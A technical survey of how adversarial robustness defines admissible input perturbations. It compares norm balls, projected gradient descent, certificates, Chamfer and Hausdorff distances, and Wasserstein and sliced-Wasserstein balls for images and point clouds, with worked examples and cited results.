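# Sliced-Wasserstein distance as a way to define admissible input perturbations in adversarial robustness

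## Inputs as distributions, and training against perturbations

Adversarial robustness concerns how machine learning models handle inputs that change after training, whether because somebody tampers with them or because a sensor fails. Any claim that a model is robust depends on a rule for which changes are allowed. An image classifier should still recognize a cat when a few pixels change, but it isn't expected to when the picture is replaced with a different photograph. The usual rule sets a distance measure and a radius, and requires correct predictions on every input in the ball of that radius around the original.

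The choice of distance determines which inputs the ball contains. Most work uses a norm, which compares two inputs coordinate by coordinate. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) proposed the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how much mass must move, and how far, to turn one input into the other. For inputs that are sets of points or words, *Distributionally Robust Set Representation Learning Under Inference-Time Element Corruption* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a ball in the sliced Wasserstein distance, which takes less computation and averages transport costs over one-dimensional projections.

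### The min-max objective

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, that takes an input $x$ and returns a score for each possible label. A loss function $\ell$ turns those scores and the true label $y$ into one number, which is low when the scores favour $y$. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training examples:

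$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

This objective has no term for inputs near $x$, so a model can reach a low average loss and still fail a short distance away from its training examples. Robust training adds the missing term. Write $\Gamma(x)$ for the admissible perturbations of $x$, the changed versions that the robustness requirement covers. The rule that fixes $\Gamma(x)$ for every $x$ is the threat model. The objective becomes

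$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in \Gamma(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big].$$

For a fixed model and example, the inner maximization searches $\Gamma(x)$ for the version of the example with the highest loss. The outer minimization then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce that loss. This usually changes which version has the highest loss, so training alternates between the two steps. If $\Gamma(x)$ contains only $x$, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Enlarging $\Gamma(x)$ never lowers the inner maximum.

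Evaluation uses the same $\Gamma$ with the model frozen. Finding a misclassified $x'$ inside $\Gamma(x)$ proves that the model fails there, but a search that finds none proves much less, because it may have stopped at a poor local maximum. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) points out that iterative methods can only approximate the inner maximization unless the loss is concave in the input, which it generally is not for neural networks.

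Chen and colleagues first write the objective in a slightly more general form, where the inner step maximizes the expected loss by choosing a probability distribution over corrupted inputs. They then replace the distribution with a single corrupted input. The two forms are equivalent if every distribution over the allowed inputs is available, because an average of losses cannot exceed the largest of them.

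### Attackers, faulty sensors and the label

An adversarial perturbation depends on the model under attack, because the attacker optimizes it against that model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole network and can follow the gradient of the loss to a damaging input. In a black-box attack, the attacker has limited or no knowledge of the network and has to probe it from outside.

Natural corruption does not depend on the model's weaknesses. For example, a depth sensor adds stray points to a scanned object, or a record loses some of its elements. Chen and colleagues simulate this kind of corruption with random changes that don't use the loss. In two of their tasks, ranking similar sets and expanding a topic from seed keywords, they delete, add or replace elements at random. For scanned objects, they replace randomly chosen points with new ones drawn uniformly from the box that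 encloses the object. They do this to about 10 per cent of the elements in a mild condition and 40 per cent in a severe one.

The min-max objective applies to both attacks and random corruption. A model with low loss at the worst point of $\Gamma(x)$ also has low loss under any random corruption that lands inside $\Gamma(x)$. But a model can handle a thousand random corruptions and still fail on one that an attacker finds. If the only threat is random corruption, training against the worst case may use model capacity on inputs that would almost never occur. Chen and colleagues train against an approximate worst case but test on random corruption, so their results are evidence about faulty data, not attackers.

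Both cases assume that an admissible change keeps the true label. The $y$ in the inner maximization is the label of the original $x$, and the objective uses it for every $x'$ in $\Gamma(x)$. Chen and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and justify it by saying that the corruption affects a small fraction of elements and leaves the theme of the set unchanged. Their severe condition, at 40 per cent, fits that description less well.

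Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, build label preservation into the distance by treating any change of label as infinitely far. A changed input therefore keeps its recorded label, whether or not that label still fits. If words about cooking replace the seed words of a football topic one by one, the topic changes at some point, but no formula for $\Gamma$ identifies that point. The formula does reveal a contradiction when the radius is too large. If two training inputs with different labels lie within the radius of each other, each is an admissible perturbation of the other, and the objective requires the model to give both labels to the same input.

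### Turning an input into a distribution

A point cloud is a collection of positions in space that together trace the surface of an object. The clouds that Chen and colleagues use have 1,024 points each. No point comes first, so any reordering of the list describes the same object, and a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison of two lists depends on an order that means nothing. The way out is to treat the cloud as a probability distribution. For a set $S = \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$, the empirical measure is

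$$\mu_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \delta_{x_i},$$

where $\delta_{x_i}$ stands for one unit of mass sitting exactly at $x_i$. Each point carries mass $1/n$, and because a sum ignores the order of its terms, the order disappears.

The total mass of $\mu_S$ is always one, so a cloud of 1,024 points can be compared directly with a damaged version that has 1,000. However, $\mu_S$ does not encode the number of elements, so listing every element of a set twice leaves its empirical measure unchanged. This hardly matters for the shape of a chair, but it might for the contents of a shopping basket.

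An embedding maps words to vectors and places words with related meanings near each other. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) describes a document as a distribution with mass at each word's vector in proportion to how often the word occurs. Replacing a word with a close synonym then moves a little mass a short distance, and replacing it with an unrelated word moves the same mass much further. A set of keywords is the special case in which every word has equal weight.

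Wong and colleagues treat each pixel of a greyscale image as a location and its brightness as the mass there, so shifting the image sideways moves its mass sideways. Perturbing an image changes the masses at fixed locations, whereas perturbing a point cloud moves points whose masses are fixed. Peyré notes that an optimization problem often stays convex when only the masses change, but usually loses convexity when the locations move. Searching over perturbed point clouds is therefore likely to be harder than searching over perturbed images.

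Images also differ in total brightness, while a probability distribution must have total mass one. Dividing each image by its total solves this but discards overall brightness. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) accounts for brightness by making the perturbation budget proportional to the image's total mass. Whatever the convention, a radius in one distance does not translate directly into a radius in another. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) notes that the raw numbers are not comparable because a norm is defined on the space of pixels and a Wasserstein distance on the space of distributions.

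### Couplings and the 2-Wasserstein distance

Take two distributions, one with masses $a_i$ at points $x_i$ and the other with masses $b_j$ at points $y_j$. A coupling is a table of nonnegative numbers $P_{ij}$, where $P_{ij}$ is the mass that travels from $x_i$ to $y_j$. Row $i$ must add up to $a_i$, so that all the mass leaves, and column $j$ must add up to $b_j$, so that the right amount arrives. The 2-Wasserstein distance, $W$ from here on, takes the cheapest such table when the price of a trip is its squared length:

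$$W(\mu,\nu) = \Big(\min_{P}\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\|x_i - y_j\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Two points on a line are enough to see it work. Let $\mu$ have mass $\tfrac12$ at 0 and $\tfrac12$ at 4, and let $\nu$ have mass $\tfrac12$ at 1 and $\tfrac12$ at 7. Let $s$ be the mass that goes from 0 to 1. Everything else follows from $s$: the remaining $\tfrac12 - s$ at 0 goes to 7, the point at 1 collects its missing $\tfrac12 - s$ from 4, and the last $s$ goes from 4 to 7. The total cost is

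$$s\cdot 1 + (\tfrac12 - s)\cdot 49 + (\tfrac12 - s)\cdot 9 + s\cdot 9 = 29 - 48s.$$

$s$ ranges from 0 to $\tfrac12$, and the transport cost is smallest at $s = \tfrac12$, where it equals 5, so $W = \sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. This plan matches the points in order, lower to lower and higher to higher.

Under the Euclidean norm, by contrast, the distance between two lists depends on the order of their entries. The lists $(0,4)$ and $(1,7)$ are $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ apart. Reordering the second list as $(7,1)$, which is the same set, raises the distance to $\sqrt{58} \approx 7.62$, while $W$ stays at 2.24.

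The Wasserstein distance needs no special treatment for missing elements. Deleting the point at 0 from $\mu$ leaves all the mass at 4. Half of the mass has moved a distance of 4, so $W^2 = \tfrac12\cdot 16 = 8$ and $W \approx 2.83$. In the reverse direction, the single point has to split its mass between two destinations, which a coupling allows but a rule that sends each point to exactly one place does not.

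Peyré proves that the Wasserstein distance is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric, is zero only between identical distributions, and satisfies the triangle inequality. The exponent need not be 2. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* compares norms and transport using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which weights mass by the distance it moves rather than by the square of that distance.

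### A ball around one input, or around the whole dataset

Research on robustness uses the phrase "Wasserstein ball" for two different objects. A per-input ball surrounds a single input, and the mass that moves belongs to the elements of that input: its points, words or pixels. A data-distribution ball surrounds the training set, and there the mass that moves consists of whole labelled examples. With $N$ training examples $z_i$ and $\widehat{P} = \frac1N\sum_i \delta_{z_i}$, training against a data-distribution ball of radius $\varepsilon$ means minimizing

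$$\sup_{Q:\; W_p(Q,\widehat{P}) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell\big],$$

where $W_p$ is the Wasserstein distance with exponent $p$. This is distributionally robust optimization, or DRO. The sliced ball of Chen and colleagues is a per-input ball, although their title and method name both speak of distributional robustness.

A per-input ball limits each example's displacement separately, while a data-distribution ball with $p = 2$ limits only the average squared displacement. With four training examples, the worst case may therefore move one of them by $2\varepsilon$ and leave the other three unchanged. With 10,000 examples, one could move by $100\varepsilon$. Le and colleagues distinguish any finite $p$, which lets the size of the perturbation vary across inputs, from $p = \infty$, which limits the largest displacement and so holds every input to $\varepsilon$. For $p = \infty$, Peyré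 states that, under mild conditions on the loss and the space, the worst-case loss over the data-distribution ball equals the weighted sum of the worst-case losses in separate balls around each example.

That result partly justifies the name that Chen and colleagues chose. If the examples are sets and the distance between them is the sliced Wasserstein distance, their objective is a DRO problem with $p = \infty$ where Peyré's conditions hold. Each set still has its own budget, which cannot be transferred to another set. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, who compare the two objectives, call using a separate ball around each example plain robust optimization, and it gives no protection against a shift of the dataset as a whole.

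The two are easy to confuse in code as well. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues study a version of DRO that replaces the hard radius with a penalty $\lambda$ per unit of squared displacement, and duality turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\widehat{P}}\Big[\max_{z}\big\{\ell(z) - \lambda\|z - \widehat{Z}\|^2\big\}\Big],$$

where $\widehat{Z}$ is a training example drawn from $\widehat{P}$. An implementation loops over examples and pushes each one uphill, just as adversarial training with a norm ball does. The difference is that every example pays the same price for moving and none has a cap.

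Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, took networks that already resisted per-input attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images, and trained them further against a data-distribution ball with $p = 2$, in which all images share one perturbation budget. At each step of their attack, an image moves in proportion to the size of its loss gradient divided by the root mean square of that size over the whole training set, so more sensitive images move further. The attack uses a loss that is flat on images the network already gets wrong, so those images do not move. The extra training improved robustness to distributional attacks and kept robustness to per-input attacks at its earlier level, with smaller gains for networks whose first training had used 20 to 100 million synthetic images. Because the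 dataset-wide average changes with every update of the network, Bai and colleagues estimated it from a random tenth of the training set and smoothed the estimate over time. A per-input ball needs no such estimate, because $\Gamma(x)$ depends only on $x$ and the radius.

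## The case for norm balls

The norm ball is the simplest per-input ball, and most tools for robust training and testing assume one. Write a changed input as $x' = x + \delta$, where $\delta$ lists the change in every coordinate. The two usual ways to measure $\delta$ are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \Big(\sum_i \delta_i^2\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|,$$

and the norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains every $x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ ball caps each coordinate separately. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the common radius of 8/255 lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The $\ell_2$ ball caps the total, so the attacker can spend it all on one coordinate or spread it thinly.

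The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ balls can contain very different perturbations. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74, well outside the usual $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. But the $\ell_2$ ball contains a change of 0.5 to a single value, about 127 intensity steps, which is outside the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255.

### Projected gradient descent

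An attack that follows the gradient of the loss soon leaves the ball and needs a way back in. Projection finds the nearest point of the ball in Euclidean distance, and for both norms it has a closed form:

$$P_\infty(\delta)_i = \max(-\varepsilon, \min(\varepsilon, \delta_i)), \qquad P_2(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\big(1, \varepsilon / \|\delta\|_2\big).$$

Projecting a perturbation onto an $\ell_\infty$ ball clips each coordinate, while projecting it onto an $\ell_2$ ball shrinks the whole vector. With radius 1, the perturbation $(3,4)$ becomes $(1,1)$ under $\ell_\infty$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ under $\ell_2$. Either projection takes one or two passes over the coordinates, and because the ball is convex, the nearest point in Euclidean distance is unique.

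Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard attack built on this projection. Despite its name it climbs the loss. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, describe the version that most people use:

1. Choose a starting $\delta$ inside the ball. This can be zero, but *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) uses a random point.
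2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest for the chosen norm. This is $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ for $\ell_\infty$ and $\alpha g / \|g\|_2$ for $\ell_2$.
4. Project back onto the ball, and clip any pixel value that has left the valid range.
5. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out.

The step uses the sign of the gradient $g$ because a small step $v$ raises the loss by about $v \cdot g$. If no coordinate of $v$ may exceed $\alpha$ in magnitude, the best choice gives every coordinate magnitude $\alpha$ and the sign of the matching coordinate of $g$. The step has a fixed length because, as Maini and colleagues note, raw gradients at the original examples are usually too small to make progress.

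PGD also fits easily into training. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the model's parameters equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case input, so training can treat the $x'$ that the attack produces like any other example. The theorem requires the exact maximum, which PGD does not guarantee, and Maini and colleagues concede that it doesn't strictly apply. They still find good robustness in practice, at least against the norm used in training. Evaluation can need far more computation than training. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong attack may take thousands of iterations to give an accurate estimate. Each iteration needs a gradient through the whole network, and the projection adds almost no computation to that.

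### Shared benchmarks and certificates

A fixed norm and radius also let researchers compare models trained by different groups. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs every model through AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines all 186 robust models on RobustBench's four tracks, each of which fixes a dataset, a norm and a radius. On the CIFAR-10 track with $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, the most robust model classified 93.6 per cent of clean images correctly and 75.28 per cent under attack.

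Bunzel's main concern was how much this robustness reduces accuracy on clean images. He compared each robust model with an ordinarily trained one of the same architecture, or a related one where he had no exact match. On that CIFAR-10 track, the robust models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate. The gap was 3.50 points on the $\ell_2$ track and 17.47 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 13.96 points. Since all four tracks use a norm, these figures don't show how much of the lost accuracy is due to the norm ball and how much to robust training in general.

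Norm balls also have the most developed methods for proving robustness. A certificate is a radius within which no perturbation can change the model's prediction. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, compare the main routes to one:

- Complete verification either proves that a prediction is stable or finds a counterexample. For common networks the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.
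- Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and raising that probability takes more computation. The model usually needs training on noisy inputs too, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out.
- A Lipschitz-bounded network has a known constant $L$, such that moving the input by a distance $d$ moves the vector of class scores by at most $Ld$. It needs only one evaluation of the network per certificate.

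For the $\ell_2$ norm, the Lipschitz certificate is

$$C(x) = \frac{F_{\text{top}}(x) - F_{\text{second}}(x)}{L\sqrt{2}},$$

where the numerator is the gap between the two highest scores. If $L = 1$ and those scores are 2.1 and 0.7, no perturbation with $\ell_2$ norm below about 0.99 can change the predicted class. The prediction may still be wrong, in which case the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid $L$, but usually one so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Designers therefore build every layer with constant 1 and train for wide gaps between scores. This doesn't carry over easily to transformers, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

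Brau and colleagues define robustness for any distance, but their certificate is for norms. A proof over the wrong set of perturbations has limited use, however tight it is. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) makes this point about network traffic, where a certificate has to cover the changes an attacker can make.

### When coordinates have no fixed meaning

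A norm compares point clouds row by row, although the order of the rows is arbitrary. If a square's corners are listed as $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$, swapping the first and last rows leaves the set unchanged. But each of those rows changes by a squared distance of 2, so the $\ell_2$ distance between the two lists is $\sqrt{2+2} = 2$. Moving the corner $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$ also gives a distance of 2, even though it deforms the square.

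The swap matters less than it seems to if the model is a set encoder, which maps a set to one vector regardless of the order of its elements. PGD moves the rows of the list it receives, so it doesn't need to swap them. If some reordering of a changed set lies inside the norm ball, the encoder gives the changed set the same output as that reordering. Robustness over the norm ball therefore already covers small movements of the points in every order. Row numbers are a problem when comparing two separate scans of an object, because row 7 of one scan need not correspond to row 7 of the other.

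Changes in the number of elements are a more serious problem. The difference between a list of 1,024 points and a list of 1,000 points is undefined, so it has no norm. *Eidos* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines the norm for point clouds on the assumption that both clouds have the same number of points and that every point has a known partner. Filling the gaps with zeros makes the distance computable, but the result is a poor measure of how much the set has changed. If we delete $(0,0)$ from the square, move the other rows up, and fill the last row with $(0,0)$, the set is unchanged, yet the $\ell_2$ distance is $\sqrt6 \approx 2.45$. Deleting $(1,1)$ and filling its row with zeros does change the set, but gives a smaller distance of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$.

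Replacing points keeps their number fixed, but an $\ell_\infty$ ball is a poor model of this change. A faulty sensor may put one point on the far side of an object and leave the others unchanged. A radius large enough to allow that error also allows every other point to move just as far.

Although images have fixed coordinates, a small shift can still produce a large $\ell_2$ distance. If a single white pixel on a black background moves sideways, the $\ell_2$ distance is $\sqrt2$ whether it moves one place or ten. On a 32 by 32 greyscale image with black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting the stripes by one pixel, with wraparound at the edge, flips every value and gives a distance of 32, the largest possible. Wasserstein attacks on images avoid this by using a distance that grows with how far the brightness moves.

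*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem in a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and a change in saturation each have an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 240/255 and leave the fruit recognizable. Another perturbation with the same norm turns the picture into one of a different class, so any $\ell_\infty$ ball that allows the first three perturbations also allows this one.

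### Matching, Chamfer and Hausdorff

One reply is to match the points before measuring. For two sets of $n$ points, take the smallest $\ell_2$ distance over all pairings $\pi$:

$$\min_\pi \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n \|x_i - x'_{\pi(i)}\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The row swap now has distance 0, and moving the corner to $(3,1)$ still has distance 2. But this distance is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two empirical measures, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, because when two sets have the same number of equally weighted points, some optimal coupling matches the points one to one. Defending the norm ball this way therefore already means using optimal transport and having to find the best pairing.

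Chamfer and Hausdorff distances avoid that work by letting several points share a neighbour. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, define them for an original cloud $P$ with $n$ points and a changed cloud $P'$ with $n'$ points as

$$C(P',P) = \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{p'\in P'}\min_{p\in P}\|p'-p\|^2 + \frac1n\sum_{p\in P}\min_{p'\in P'}\|p-p'\|^2,$$

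$$H(P',P) = \max_{p'\in P'}\min_{p\in P}\|p'-p\|^2.$$

Chamfer distance averages the squared distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, then adds the averages for the two directions. This Hausdorff distance takes the largest of these squared distances among the changed points. Both ignore order and allow clouds of different sizes. For the square, swapping rows gives a distance of 0 under either. Moving the corner to $(3,1)$ gives a Chamfer distance of $\tfrac44 + \tfrac14 = 1.25$ and a Hausdorff distance of 4.

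Wen and colleagues use both the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances because the Chamfer distance is an average, which a few stray points barely affect. If one point in a cloud of 1,024 lies a distance of 1 from the object, it adds about 0.001 to the Chamfer distance but makes the Hausdorff distance at least 1. Definitions also vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues keep only the first sum of the Chamfer distance, which gives 1 for the moved corner instead of 1.25.

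These distances can be 0 even when the change is large. If three legs are removed from a scanned chair, every remaining point coincides with an original point, so the Hausdorff distance above and the one-sided Chamfer distance are both 0. The two-sided Chamfer distance is positive in this case, but it does not compare how many points each set has at a location. For example, if one set has 99 elements at 0 and one at 1, and another has one at 0 and 99 at 1, every element has an exact match in the other set. The Chamfer distance is therefore 0, although 98 per cent of the mass has moved.

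Attacks on point clouds mostly use the two distances as penalties or scores, and use a norm for the hard limit. Wen and colleagues minimize a misclassification loss plus a weighted sum of Chamfer distance, Hausdorff distance and a term for changes in local curvature. Zhang and colleagues first find any misclassified cloud, then reduce several distances in turn while keeping it misclassified, and report that some of the distances conflict. In *PWAVEP*, a study of defences, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Chamfer distance as a common objective for attacks meant to escape notice. They also show that if each point stays matched to its original, the Chamfer distance is at most $\tfrac2n\|\delta\|_2^2$. A small $\ell_2$ norm therefore guarantees a small Chamfer distance, but the row swap shows that a small Chamfer distance does not guarantee a small $\ell_2$ norm.

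In *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) set an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.16 for clouds scaled to a unit cube. Their SubAttack method splits a cloud into four random parts and, at each step, moves the combination of parts with the best trade-off between lower classification loss and less distortion. It measures distortion by combining Chamfer distance, Hausdorff distance and $\ell_2$ norm. They compared SubAttack with the attack of Wen and colleagues, using PointNet, a widely used set encoder, and objects from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed shapes. Both attacks succeeded every time. SubAttack had the smaller Chamfer distance (0.000081 against 0.000655) but the larger Hausdorff distance (0.0072 against 0.0056), so which attack counts as less noticeable depends on the distance used.

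One likely reason norms still set the budget is that they make projection simple. Averaging the square's original list with its row-swapped version puts the first and last points both at $(0.5, 0.5)$. Both lists describe the original square, so they lie at distance 0 from it, but their average is a different set, at Chamfer distance 0.5. A Chamfer ball around the square with a radius below 0.5 therefore contains both lists but not their average, so it isn't convex in the coordinates. The same argument applies to any distance that ignores order and separates different sets. The simple projection used in PGD depends on the same row numbers that make a norm unsuitable for comparing sets.

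### Projected Displacement

Muthukumar and colleagues keep the coordinates and the convexity but drop the requirement that every direction have the same limit. Their threat model, Projected Displacement, limits movement towards other classes. For an input $x$, each training example $\tilde x$ with a different label defines an unsafe direction $u$, the unit vector from $x$ to $\tilde x$. The threat of a perturbation is

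$$d(x,\delta) = \max_u \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle, 0)}{\beta\,\|\tilde x - x\|_2},$$

where $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ measures how far $\delta$ moves along $u$ and $\beta$ is $\tfrac12$ by default. The threat reaches 1 when a perturbation covers half the distance towards an example of another class.

Suppose $x$ is at $(0,0)$ and the only example with a different label is at $(4,0)$. The perturbation $(1,0)$ has threat 0.5, while $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have threat 0, although all three have norm 1. At another input, the unsafe directions and their limits would be different. Each direction contributes one linear constraint, so the admissible set is convex, and scaling a perturbation outside it by the ratio of the allowed threshold to its threat brings it back inside. An iterative method finds the exact projection but takes more computation.

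The limits can be no better than the sample of training examples used to set them. Muthukumar and colleagues use 50 representatives of each class, which gives 49,950 unsafe directions on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so some directions are always at right angles to every unsafe one. Only the valid range of pixel values limits changes along those directions.

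Muthukumar and colleagues took six ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench and intersected the new admissible set with an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 16/255. The best model's robust accuracy rose from 25 to 32 per cent. XCiT-L12 rose from 4 to 17 per cent and moved from last place to fifth. Some increase is expected because the intersection is smaller than the ball. They also ran AutoAttack for the $\ell_\infty$ ball and projected its results afterwards, so an attack designed for the smaller set might find more failures. The change in ranking is more informative because it suggests that some models scored low on the $\ell_\infty$ test partly because of perturbations that move an image towards another class.

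For point clouds, Projected Displacement still depends on row order. It computes each unsafe direction by subtracting one input from another, so reordering the rows of a training cloud changes the direction and the resulting limit.

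## The case for the full Wasserstein ball

Wong and colleagues argue that the budget for an image perturbation should depend on how far brightness moves, which a norm on pixel values doesn't measure. Suppose a row of ten pixels is white on the left half and black on the right, with brightness scaled to a total mass of one, so that each white pixel holds 0.2. Shifting the picture one place to the right changes two pixels by 0.2 each and moves all of the mass one place, for a transport cost of 1. Turning the whole row an even grey changes every pixel by only 0.1 but moves half of the mass five places, for a transport cost of 2.5. The shift is therefore the larger change in the $\ell_\infty$ norm but the smaller one in transport cost.

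This example uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, $W_1$. Wong and colleagues use $W_1$ with the Euclidean distance between pixel positions, and in colour images they let mass move only within its own colour channel. A radius of 0.1 then lets 10 per cent of the mass move by one pixel, or 1 per cent by ten pixels.

Measurements on real images fit the argument. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues shifted the CIFAR-10 test images by 5, 10 and 20 per cent of their width. The average $W_1$ distances were 1.0, 2.0 and 3.7, roughly in proportion to the shift, while the average $\ell_2$ distance only doubled, from 41.0 to 82.6.

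The ball is also convex, because the pixel positions are fixed and only the masses change. Averaging the couplings that produce two perturbed images gives a coupling for the averaged image, and its transport cost is the average of their costs. Projected gradient descent can therefore work here as it does for norm balls, provided one can compute the projection.

### The projected Sinkhorn attack

Projection onto a norm ball takes a pass or two over the coordinates. For a Wasserstein ball, even checking whether an image lies inside means finding a coupling with $n^2$ entries for $n$ pixels. Let $x$ be the original image, $w$ the image after a gradient step, and $C_{ij}$ the distance between pixels $i$ and $j$. Wong and colleagues look for the projected image $z$ and a coupling $P$ by solving

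$$\min_{z,\,P}\; \tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2 + \tfrac1\lambda\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij},$$

where the rows of $P$ add up to $x$, the columns add up to $z$, and the transport cost $\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Without the second term this would be the exact projection. The second term is an entropy term, which favours couplings that spread mass widely, and a larger $\lambda$ weakens it. Its benefit is that the best coupling must have the form

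$$P_{ij} = u_i\, e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\, v_j,$$

where $\psi \ge 0$ acts as a price per unit of distance. That leaves $2n+1$ unknowns instead of $n^2$.

The ordinary Sinkhorn algorithm finds $u$ and $v$ for two fixed images by rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix in turn. In a projection, $z$ and $\psi$ are unknown as well, so the attack adds a step:

1. Take a gradient step that raises the loss, which gives $w$.
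2. Rescale the rows of $P$ so that each pixel sends out exactly the mass it has in $x$.
3. Rescale the columns so that they add up to an image $z$ close to $w$.
4. Compute the transport cost, then raise $\psi$ if the cost exceeds $\varepsilon$ and lower it if the cost is below $\varepsilon$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values settle, then take $z$ as the new image and return to step 1.

The resulting $z$ lies inside the ball, as Wong and colleagues point out, so the entropy term never produces an inadmissible image. But it does keep $z$ from being the nearest admissible image to $w$, which turned out to matter a great deal.

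The other difficulty is the number of pixel pairs. One colour channel of a 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels, so a full coupling has about 1.05 million entries. Wong and colleagues let mass move only within a $k \times k$ window around its starting pixel, which cuts the work per iteration from order $n^2$ to order $nk^2$. With $k = 5$, the coupling has at most 25,600 entries. Every image this restricted search produces is still in the full ball, but no mass can move more than two pixels horizontally or vertically. For a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images, a projection took 30 to 40 iterations of about 0.02 seconds each, so a full attack of 400 gradient steps took around five minutes.

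At radius 0.1, the attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.7 to 3 per cent. A radius of 0.01 was enough to make the classifier get a quarter of the images wrong. Adversarial training with a shorter version of the attack raised accuracy at radius 0.1 to 76 per cent, and accuracy on clean images was 80.7 per cent. The accuracy of a smaller network with certified robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes of 2/255 fell only from 66 to 61 per cent, although it had not been trained on Wasserstein perturbations. All these results come from one 2019 attack, and stronger attacks published the following year lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy further.

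### Dimming, clipping and a better gradient step

Hu and colleagues found a fault in Wong and colleagues' definition of the ball. The definition scales every image to a total mass of one before measuring distance, so a dimmed copy of an image is at distance 0 from the original. Hu and colleagues dimmed every test image in MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, by a factor of 30. The model that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86 per cent of the dimmed images. The original attack did not exploit this fault because it restored each image's total brightness after projecting.

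The attack's second fault was that it clipped pixel values to the valid range after each projection. Clipping is harmless in an $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ ball around a valid image, because it only brings each coordinate closer to its original value. In a Wasserstein ball, clipping a pixel that is too bright removes mass, and the clipped image may lie outside the ball. The original attack usually used less than half of its budget, so its images rarely left the ball. When Hu and colleagues combined clipping with stronger attacks, the images exceeded the budget by 50 per cent on average, and in some cases by over 200 per cent.

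Their repaired ball requires the same total brightness and valid pixel values:

$$\mathcal{B}(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : W_1(x,x')\le\varepsilon,\;\; \|x'\|_1=\|x\|_1,\;\; 0\le x'_i\le 1\}.$$

Here $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the pixel values. The cap on each pixel adds one more set of unknowns to the Sinkhorn iterations. This raised the time to attack the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes, but starting each projection from the previous solution cut it to 38.

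Hu and colleagues also changed the gradient step. Wong and colleagues had used the sign of the gradient, which moves every pixel by the same amount. Hu and colleagues used the gradient itself, which puts more of the change where it raises the loss most, and they took much larger steps. They tested both attacks on the defended CIFAR-10 model from 2019, at a radius of about 0.1 if an image counts as 1,024 pixels. The model's accuracy was 82 per cent under the old attack, 55 per cent when only the step size was increased, and 20 per cent under the new attack, so both changes contributed.

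### Searching over couplings

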